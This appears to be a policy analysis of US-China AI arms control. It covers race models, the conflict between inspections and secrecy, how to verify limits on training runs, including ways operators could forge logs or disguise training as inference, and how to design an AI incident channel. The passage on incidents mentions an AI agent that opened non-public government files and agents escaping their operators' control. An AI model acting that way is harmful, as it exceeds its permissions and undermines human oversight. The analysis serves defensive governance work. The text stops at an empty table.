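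Scholars disagree about the size of T, the payoff from racing while the rival pauses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures each country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses alone always loses by this measure, so T is well above R, the payoff when neither races. If ψ is 1, an exchange that improves both countries' AI equally makes neither more secure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by contrast, gives a country that races alone a payoff of 3, the same as if neither races, partly because rivals may steal much of a lead and racing makes a catastrophe more likely. When T equals R, a country gains nothing by cheating, however long the cheating takes to detect.

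A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the other side can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a game in which a government that breaks out late can't be stopped or punished. If an undetected programme could produce a decisive advantage in four months, a six-month lag would be useless whatever the values of T and q. In the same game, verification is worth at most the difference between a country's payoffs from mutual compliance and from a race, which is R − P in the notation used here.

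### If disaster is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. Two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word, and racing towards it with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the whole benefit of winning. Depending on how great the harm is, how far apart the rivals are and how much the winner gains, the model leads to one of four situations:

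- Both states prefer to pause whatever the other does, because the harm would be so great.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses, and the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

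Transparency about conduct would help most in the third situation, where the only obstacle is doubt about what the other side is doing. It would do little in the second, since states that want to race will race even with perfect information. When the leader pauses alone, seeing its restraint might even encourage the trailing state to keep racing.

Which of these describes the United States and China depends on what their leaders believe about AI, and the evidence about their beliefs is mixed. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and its 15 per cent figure is an assumption based on expert surveys. Two of its seven contributors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its useful point is that a pause can be in a state's own interest, so an agreement need not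 rely on generosity.

### When inspections are a threat

Detecting cheating quickly usually requires access to a rival's sites, which reveals more than whether the rival is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit weapons. A government could prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

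In one model of arms control, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, the two cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

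The earlier numbers show how this can happen. Suppose inspectors have the same chance of catching a cheat in every period. For compliance to be worthwhile, that chance must be at least

(T − R)(1 − q) / [q(R − P)],

or about 11 per cent when T is 5. If the inspected country can safely accept inspections with a 15 per cent chance of catching it, a deal is possible. If T rises to 7, the required chance doubles to 22 per cent, which is more than the country can accept.

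Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A better way of hiding unrelated secrets from inspectors could therefore help as much as a better way of catching cheats. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

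Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and invaded in 2003. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 went better because countries could learn how many large warships their rivals were building through ordinary intelligence work, without sending inspectors into the shipyards. These cases support the theory but don't show how often the trade-off prevented an agreement, rather than domestic politics or hostility.

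Chip controls create a similar problem for companies. A Chinese company that let American inspectors verify its safety tests would risk revealing which chips it was using and where.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They examined how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones for 24 military technologies, and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

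| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few technical barriers to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections are possible because they reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets from civilian reactors, but they accepted inspections partly to show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

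Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this grid the "dead zone" and expect AI to belong there. An inspector trying to tell whether a model is meant for programmers or for military hackers might need to see its code and instructions, which could reveal how the inspected country's weapons or leading companies work.

Their pessimism is convincing for limits on military uses of AI, but less so for AI agreements in general. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors can more easily check whether a country is producing material for nuclear bombs than whether it is turning that material into weapons, because production takes place at a few large sites. Training a frontier model also takes large data centres, so a limit on training might be easier to check than a ban on military use. Inspectors would still need tools that don't expose everything else in the data centre. A tense relationship doesn't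 rule out agreement either, since War on the Rocks notes that governments have managed arms control when relations were bad as well as when they were good.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour, such as attacks on certain targets, rather than capabilities. A hospital or bank can see the effects of a cyberattack without inspecting anyone's model. But governments would learn of a violation only after the damage, which may be tolerable for a brief power cut but not for an AI system that has escaped control.

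### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker that is aware of all its own actions. Neither the US nor China fits that description, because private companies build the AI systems. A government could sign an agreement in good faith and learn months later that one of its companies had broken it. A rival that retaliated at once would be punishing a government that hadn't known about the violation.

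Coe and Vaynman's model and the repeated game also assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. But an AI agent's accidental escape may look very much like a deliberate breach. If states respond to every apparent breach by permanently abandoning the agreement, one mistake ends it. Milder penalties would make the agreement more likely to survive mistakes but would deter cheating less.

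The two sides' knowledge is also more unequal than the race models allow, because Chinese companies release more of their best AI systems for anyone to test than American companies do. Governments can also affect what each side knows by exaggerating, as Khrushchev did, keeping quiet or spying. Emery-Xu and colleagues take each side's knowledge as given and leave those choices to later work.

Finally, AI has no agreed finishing line, and developers earn money from each model along the way. Nobody knows the real values of e, m, T or q. The percentages in this section show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

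### Which kinds of transparency come out best

Models of AI races most strongly support promptly sharing narrow information about conduct, such as whether a company ran an agreed test before releasing an AI system or stopped using one that failed. Such reports let each side respond to what its rival has done, and "tested and passed" reveals much less about a system than its scores would.

Sharing information about capabilities is a poorer choice for the United States and China at present. It would help most when rivals are far apart or not very worried about losing, but leaders in both countries describe a close and bitter contest. The main risk comes from disclosing unreleased models, which could show each government that the other is closer than it thought.

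In every race model, the danger comes from having to choose between safety and speed. Sharing safety methods could reduce the need to make that choice. A technique that makes an AI system safer without delaying it is useful regardless of who is ahead. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that safety work may also improve a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive information.

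Promises about intentions are the hardest to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise works only if an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and AI might make that gain enormous. Leaders and their aims also change, so a sincere promise today is weak evidence of what a later president with much more power would do. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival doubts that AI will give anyone such an advantage or that Washington would abuse it. That rival needs only enough reassurance to decide that waiting is safer than attacking first.

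## What could be exchanged or verified without giving away an advantage?

American and Chinese officials would risk little by telling each other how they organise safety tests, but they have good reasons to withhold the test questions and the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Verifying compliance with a limit on large training runs would be harder. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could supply some evidence fairly soon, but as of 2025 engineers had not yet built or properly tested many of the technical tools that would make cheating difficult.

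### Four risks of sharing safety research

Ben Bucknall of Oxford University and 21 colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rivals could share in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They looked for four risks:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, began as a safety technique but also made models more useful.
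- It might help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It might expose secrets about something else, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides wrote together.

They then rated four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
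|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols: written procedures for developing and releasing AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification: ways to prove a claim about an AI system | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software for safety research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

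Protocols are the safest to exchange because they mostly record what both sides already know. Research on verification is also relatively safe because the two sides can decide beforehand which claims they want to prove. The Open Skies Treaty similarly relied on limits agreed in advance. Its members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being photographed could inspect the aircraft before it took off.

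These ratings are expert judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of cooperation to future research. The safest subject for cooperation could easily be the least useful, since two governments can agree on a procedure so general that no company has to change anything.

The best-known precedent for sharing a safety technology is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design in the early 1960s, and could explain the early versions without revealing how its weapons worked. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier US-Soviet contact helped, and that a lack of contact later hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. That is a reason to begin talks on AI testing before either side has anything urgent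 to share. But RAND also warns that safety technology often has other uses. Unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a hacker.

### What the promise on testing could cover

Bessent's proposal in November to exchange best practices for testing models before release covers two of the areas in the table, protocols and evaluation methods. A protocol sets out who tests a model, at what stage and who may delay its release. Evaluation methods, such as how testers got a model to write a working attack, are riskier to share. The two governments could carry out the proposal by exchanging only protocols.

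MacCarthy and Schonander want the exchange to include methods. Each side would present its tests and safeguards for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Neither side's contribution would depend on the other's, so the two would not have to agree on the relative value of their tests. The drawback is that a government that shares a lot and learns little would have no grounds for complaint.

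The choice of delegates matters too. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Geneva talks drifted towards politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

### One evaluation, item by item

Suppose American testers want to know whether a new model could break into a bank's network on its own. Their evaluation has several parts, and the case for sharing each part is different.

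Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what skills and for what purpose. A rival would learn almost nothing from a general version, such as a small criminal gang with little expertise and a few thousand dollars. Discussing that version is useful because testers who imagine different attackers will reach different conclusions about the same AI model. Testers should not share a version based on the actual defences of American banks, because it would help people rob them.

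Most of the method is also safe to share. Chinese testers could learn how many attempts the model gets, how long each lasts, which tools it may use and how its results compare with those of human experts. They could also learn how the Americans check that the tasks were not in the model's training data. Agreeing on such points would let each country interpret the other's results and give Chinese experts the say in the tests that they have asked for.

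The exception is elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. These can be as simple as telling a model to "think step by step", which researchers found greatly improved results on many tasks and which developers later built into some of their products. A rival could use a new technique straight away to improve its own models. But if the Americans say nothing about elicitation, the Chinese can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or inadequate testing. A reasonable compromise would be to reveal how many hours the testers spent and how many attempts they made, but not the instructions that worked.

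The test questions should stay private, partly so that developers can't train on the answers. Realistic hacking tasks also contain knowledge that an attacker could use, and a well-graded set would let someone building a hacking model measure whether it was improving. The two sides could exchange a few old tasks to show the kinds of skills they test.

One country may eventually be able to run its questions on the other's model without seeing the model or revealing the questions. Confidential computing runs a program that both sides have approved on protected hardware, where neither can read the data, and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. It would be harder for the United States and China, because both would have to trust the hardware.

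Sharing test scores for models already on the market gives away fairly little, and American companies publish many of these scores. Scores for unreleased models are much more sensitive, so a government could report only whether the developer ran the agreed test and whether the model stayed below an agreed danger level, though even that reveals something if the level is high.

Testers can also describe a company's mitigations, or safeguards, in general terms. They can say that it screens requests, watches for suspicious accounts and releases a model to a few customers first, but not exactly what the screening looks for. As MacCarthy and Schonander argue, open-weight models are a promising subject for joint work because both countries would benefit from a way to make safeguards on them last.

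How much of an evaluation can be shared depends on its subject. More of a biological test would have to stay secret, because even the threat model may show a terrorist which steps are hard. A test for false or biased answers contains very little sensitive information, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could concentrate on such subjects. That would be a comfortable place to start, but chatbots' factual errors are not why the Treasury opened talks with China.

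### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Limiting large training runs would demand much more of both countries than exchanging methods. Suppose they agreed that no company would use more than a set number of calculations to train a model unless earlier versions had passed certain safety tests. Each government would want to know that the other's companies were obeying the limit.

The most detailed account of how to find out is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts but has not been through formal peer review. It covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it breaks the inspectors' job into four checks:

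1. Did the company really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work obey the rule?
3. Did the company's known data centres do any other large jobs?
4. Does anyone have large data centres or collections of chips that the inspectors don't know about?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is only about as strong as the weakest one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining six largely independent layers of evidence: features built into chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Declarations, inspections and satellite images support these layers. The table gives their assessment of the main methods.

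| Method | What it could show | Readiness in 2025 | Burden and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What chips a company has and how it used them | Reports of ownership need little new technology | Only as good as the checks on them |
| Chip counts and records | Where chips go from factory to disposal | Less technically demanding than most methods | Needs inspections and perhaps cameras; older chips are hard to trace |
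| Satellite images | Possible hidden data centres | Usable now as a supplement | Can miss sites that are underground, underwater or small |
| Power meters and other sensors | How much work known chips are doing | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved | Perhaps millions of devices; small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Network monitors | What data the chips exchange | Needs more research | The best versions need redesigned hardware; encryption can block them |
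| Features built into chips | What code and data a chip used | Basic versions are common but probably too easy to defeat | Might mean replacing millions of chips |
| Inspectors | Whether sites and equipment match the declarations | Long used in nuclear arms control | They may see other secrets, and they must know where to look |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Among the readiest | Fairly cheap; a small, loyal team could keep a secret |
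| National intelligence | Almost any violation | Already in use | Hard for other countries to check |
| Re-running parts of a log | Whether declared work took place | Researchers have done limited experiments | Needs secure computers; companies may forge logs |

### Declarations and a room that both sides guard

Companies would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they did with them. Ownership is not especially sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was much more dangerous. Information about how companies used the chips would include their models' weights, training data and code, so no company would simply hand it over.

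Baker and colleagues propose analysing it in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides protect. The inspecting country supplies the machines and guards them against tampering. The inspected country controls the building, watches the operators and decides what information leaves, which might be only the word "compliant" or "non-compliant". The room might need shielding to stop the machines from leaking information by radio.

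Inspectors could check a training log on site by repeating parts of the training. A developer normally saves a copy of its model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training. The inspectors would choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the declared training from the first, and see whether the result is very close to the second. They would not have to repeat the whole run, which could take months.

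A dishonest company might splice together logs from different runs, or write code that appears to train a model but actually loads one made earlier. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring that the training data be in a random order they can confirm. They can also test whether each checkpoint shows signs of memorizing the data it was just trained on. Someone may still devise a forgery that passes all these tests, because no theory rules it out.

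### Watching the chips

A chip with the right security features could keep a signed record of its own work. It would start up only with approved software, which would record the code and data the chip used. This would give inspectors a more precise view than any other method. But hardware makers have a poor record of building features that a determined attacker can't break. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. A government attacker with the chip in its own laboratory would have more time and money than most of those researchers. Manufacturers usually can't repair such faults once a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

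Some proposals would go further and make chips stop working unless inspectors regularly renewed a licence. This would restrict hidden data centres as well as known ones, since an unlicensed chip would be useless wherever it was. It would also give a rival a way to switch off a country's AI industry. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger, but neither government seems likely to accept the arrangement soon.

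Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them purely for security and fit them to chips already in use. Network monitors would sample the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. To keep margins of error small, nearly every AI chip in a data centre might need its own device. That would require large-scale manufacturing, since Nvidia was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One device for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

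### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini named 1,254, not counting those who built or maintained the data centres. Under the whistleblower scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, a company would regularly send employees to a nearby office run by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors would ask only questions that both sides had agreed on.

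The scheme would probably catch a company hiding something from its own government more often than a government hiding something from a rival. An engineer who talked about a secret state project would risk a treason charge, and the state could choose staff it trusted and could watch. Offers of asylum might persuade a few people to talk. AI may weaken the scheme over time by reducing the number of engineers a project needs, which would leave fewer people who might talk.

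### A data centre that declares only inference

A company that wanted to hide a training run might claim that the chips were busy with inference, the work a finished model does when it answers users. Inspectors could test this claim with simple accounting, one of three methods that Baker and colleagues set out.

A data centre has 20,000 chips. Its power meters show that all of them were active throughout a 30-day month, for a total of 14.4 million chip-hours. The operator declares that they processed 27 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, for a model with 200 billion parameters. A model of this kind needs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, so the declared work is about 1.08 × 10^25 calculations.

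Each chip could in theory do 3.6 × 10^18 calculations an hour. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum, and the inspectors estimate that a well-run operator would reach 30 per cent of it on this kind of work. The number of chip-hours that the declaration explains is then

declared calculations / (maximum calculations per chip-hour × share achieved),

which is 1.08 × 10^25 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.3), or 10 million. The other 4.4 million chip-hours are unexplained. That is as much as 6,100 chips working all month, enough to count as a large training run if it went on for several months.

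The operator may be innocent, because if its chips achieved only 21 per cent of their maximum, the declared inference would have taken all 14.4 million chip-hours. But if the operator had found a way to reach 40 per cent, the declared work would have taken only 7.5 million chip-hours, leaving 6.9 million to spare, of which the inspectors would notice only 4.4 million. If inspectors assume a higher percentage, they catch more cheating but raise more false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume a high percentage and then help honest operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

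A cheating operator would try to hide the gap by declaring more inference than it did. To cover 4.4 million chip-hours, it would have to invent about 30 per cent of the enlarged log. Inspectors could pick logged answers at random and compare them with the declared model's answers to the same questions. If every invented answer failed this test, a sample of ten would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, but engineers can control this for inference with little overhead.

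Subtler tricks would take more work to catch. The operator could run a question once and claim to have run it a thousand times, so inspectors would look for near-duplicates in the log. It could use a small model to predict the large model's outputs, so inspectors would also ask for some of the large model's intermediate calculations. Or it could declare a program full of pointless calculations and never perform them, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest trick to counter.

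Sensors that measure power use and network traffic would provide a second line of evidence. Training and inference usually use power in different patterns, and training a large model normally requires far more communication across the data centre than inference does. A skilled cheat might still be able to disguise one as the other, and researchers don't yet know how difficult that would be.

Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to verify. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the results. Making the attempts is inference, so an operator could truthfully declare that it was running inference while contributing to a training run elsewhere. Inspectors would have to find out whether the outputs were used for training, and for which model. A rule that counted only the calculations used to adjust a model's weights would miss much of the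 computation.

If the gap still remained, the inspectors should not treat it as proof of a violation. They could ask for an explanation, then investigate that site more closely, then ask for its chips to be paused during the investigation. Monthly accounting would at least be quick, since an unexplained gap would appear after one month. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to cheat, the agreement held if each could detect a violation within six months.

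### When algorithms improve

A limit expressed in calculations becomes less effective as developers learn to achieve the same results with fewer of them. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that initially needed 20,000 chips would need only 2,500 three years later. Chips also become faster and more plentiful, so more people could reach a dangerous level of ability without coming near the limit.

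Baker and colleagues accept this. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Governments could gain extra time by restricting chip manufacturing or large experiments with new algorithms, but this would have considerable drawbacks. The reply is sensible but concedes a lot. A limit on training could delay a dangerous model by some years, but would be worth having only if hospitals, banks and power companies used the time to repair their systems. It would also do little about models already available, which criminals can run on a small number of chips.

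### When chips are hidden or spread out

A government could hide a data centre underground or under the sea, or divide a training run among many small sites that look ordinary from above. The best way to detect this is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips at each stage to confirm that they were where their owners said. People who work on a hidden site might also reveal it. Only a few companies have built data centres underwater, for example, and any of their employees might talk.

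Chip records would work well for future production but poorly for the millions of chips already sold, because some owners would not want to disclose how they got theirs. China also increasingly makes its own AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, which US export controls are meant to hold back. Beijing is unlikely to show the US Commerce Department how many chips those factories produce. A neutral body might be more acceptable, but it would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a large state.

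### When neither side trusts the other's hardware

Chinese officials would suspect that an American sensor was also a spying device, and Americans would suspect that a Chinese chip was misreporting its computations. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries could use monitoring devices of the same simple, published design, and that each could take apart a random sample to look for hidden parts. They add that devices disconnected from the internet would have no easy way to send information out, and that inspectors could repeat a calculation on hardware from a different supplier and compare the results.

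These precautions are convincing for a simple power meter but much less so for an advanced chip with billions of components, which is a good reason to begin with meters. The verification software could also contain a backdoor, but Bucknall and colleagues think the two sides could reduce that risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

Few people were working on any of this when Baker and colleagues wrote. They found $4.1 million in grants for one leading hardware proposal in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. American and Chinese engineers could build a power meter together and try to defeat it without either government first agreeing to a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in their Joint Verification Experiment, which tested ways of checking limits on nuclear explosions and helped advance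 their arms control talks.

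## What would make an AI incident channel work?

An incident channel can run on existing hardware, but the people at each end must know when to use it and what to say. By early December 2026, neither government had published what counts as an incident, who would answer or what a notice would contain. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Financial regulators would handle a crash and computer security staff would handle an intrusion, so the definition partly determines who should answer.

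Bessent said in November that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The country whose company runs a model can usually find out the most about what it did. But a country that discovers an intruder in its own systems also needs a way to ask whose it is, and Bessent did not mention one.

### How governments used earlier warning systems

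During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments opened a hotline between Washington and Moscow the next year. It used teleprinters instead of telephones so that each side had a written text to translate and consider. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving a US carrier were going to investigate. Soviet forces nearby could have seen the aircraft without knowing their purpose.

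Leaders also used the line to protest and to mislead. When President Jimmy Carter objected to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, quickly replied with the false claim that the Afghan government had asked for help. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, when the hacking had already been going on for months.

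The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine messages, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. The centres have handled thousands of notices about missiles and inspections, so their staff know the equipment and the forms. The staff of an AI channel used only for emergencies would not get this practice.

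The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is closer to what Bessent described. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The promise also covered unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if they created the same risk. On 9 November 1979, a training program that had got into the American warning system falsely showed a large Soviet attack. The United States apparently did not notify the Soviet Union, and Brezhnev complained to Carter about the false alarm five days later.

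Moscow was more forthcoming in October 1986, when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Ronald Reagan within about a day. American forces would have found the damaged submarine anyway, so Gorbachev had little to gain by keeping the fire secret.

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with ships and aircraft that harassed each other. It prohibited mock attacks, such as pointing guns at the other side's ships, and required the two navies to exchange information about collisions and other incidents. Officers met every year to review complaints, and the agreement survived the hostile early 1980s. American naval officials said that serious incidents became much rarer. It helped that a captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules, and that neither navy wanted collisions.

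Governments wrote the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly about that accident for more than two days, until after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. The convention requires a government to immediately tell any country that an accident may affect what kind of accident it was and when and where it happened, and to send further details as they become available. The United States and China both belong to the convention, but it sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plants were responsible, and no government reported an accident.

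### When Beijing did not pick up

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. For hours, American diplomats and officers could not get Chinese officials to answer their calls. The two militaries had signed a maritime safety agreement three years earlier, but it gave no one in China the authority to talk. Chinese officials probably stayed silent because their leaders had not yet agreed on an account of what had happened.

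Beijing's later refusals were deliberate. It suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The next February, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen the hotline, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

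These failures need different remedies. A rule that lets a duty officer acknowledge a message without asking superiors would help in a case like 2001, but not if the leadership had ordered the officer not to answer.

The military memorandum on crisis communication, which the two sides promised in September to sign as soon as possible, could fix part of this problem. Neither had announced a signature by early December. Beijing proposed the memorandum and wants it, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Kommersant. The existing military arrangements suit a collision at sea or in the air but not a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

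Working officers have kept talking in the meantime. The Pentagon reports that officials discussed additional channels on 2 and 3 November (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The maritime safety talks, which China also suspended in 2022, resumed in April 2024 and now take place twice a year (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). The latest round took place in Shanghai in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The resumption suggests that regular meetings between specialists can recover from a political rupture, although these talks took 20 months to resume.

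### What should trigger a notice

The American proposal in September was to report AI incidents that amount to national security threats. It has the same weakness as the 1971 agreement, because an official who would rather say nothing can decide that a threat isn't serious enough. A better threshold would rest on facts that an engineer can check. For example, each government could be required to notify the other, regardless of the damage done, when an AI agent running in its country enters the other's government systems or essential services without permission, or when an agent has escaped its operator's control and might reach them.

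The duty should depend on who runs the agent, not who made the model. Criminals in a third country can download a Chinese open-weight model, and Beijing would not know what they did with it.

The rule would also have to exempt deliberate spying, because both governments break into each other's computers and neither would report its own operations. The exemption is awkward because it would let a government say nothing about an intrusion it ordered, but without it both sides would be making a promise they intended to break.

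### What to say, how soon and to whom

The first notice can be short. The other side needs to know when the intrusion happened, which system the agent entered, what it opened or changed, whether the agent has been stopped and whom to contact. It does not need to know which model was involved or how the agent got around its safeguards. The notice should identify the exact system, because a warning of a possible intrusion somewhere in China would cause alarm without helping anyone repair the damage.

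The channel should also carry questions. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report produced with AI nearly led to a clash during the American war with Iran. The report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for nuclear weapons, and US forces prepared to intercept it before senior officials discovered the mistake, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. A duty to report intrusions would not have applied, because no AI agent had broken into anything. Asking Beijing about the ship might have helped, although American commanders would have hesitated to reveal which ship they were about to stop.

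Staged deadlines suit incidents that nobody understands at first. Under European Union cybersecurity rules, many organisations must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The United States and China could adopt something similar. The early warning would include only what the sender knew at the time, and the sender could correct it later without breaking a promise.

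An incident channel needs a permanently staffed duty desk at each end, with technical experts on call who can question companies. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the AI talks, but finance officials don't run such desks. The Americans could use the State Department's risk reduction centre, which already works this way with Moscow. China might choose its foreign ministry, which has the diplomats, or the Cyberspace Administration, which knows the companies. The two desks should exchange a test message every day, so that they discover a fault or a refusal before an emergency.

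Confidentiality would encourage reporting, up to a point. A company will tell its government less if it expects the incident to appear in *Global Times* the next morning. But the receiving government must still be able to warn the hospital or ministry whose system the agent entered, and third countries may need a warning too. The two governments could keep notices private for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless the sender agrees to earlier release. The nuclear convention similarly lets a government mark some of the information it gives as confidential.

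The 2001 collision shows why the rules should separate a notice from an admission of fault. The two sides spent much of the American crew's 11 days in detention arguing about wording. China released the crew after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the American plane's landing without permission. American officials insisted that the letter was not an apology, while Chinese media presented it as one. For AI incidents, the two governments could agree on a form stating that the sender does not accept responsibility by giving notice and that the receiver will not use the notice itself as grounds for sanctions or charges.

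Such a clause would not remove all the legal risk. Under international law, a government is not normally responsible for everything a private company does, but it should not knowingly let people use its territory to harm another state. A notice proves that the government knew, so if the agent caused harm again a week later, Washington could not plead ignorance. That gives officials a reason to stop the agent before they send the notice, but it also tempts them to delay sending it.

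### If the Australian portal had been Chinese

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government data portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, at least ten days after OpenAI did. Australia is a close American ally, so its officials had little reason to suspect an American attack.

Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the incident channel had already been working, giving the company a day to tell Washington and Washington a day to tell Beijing.

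| Date in 2026 | What happened | With a Chinese portal and a working channel |
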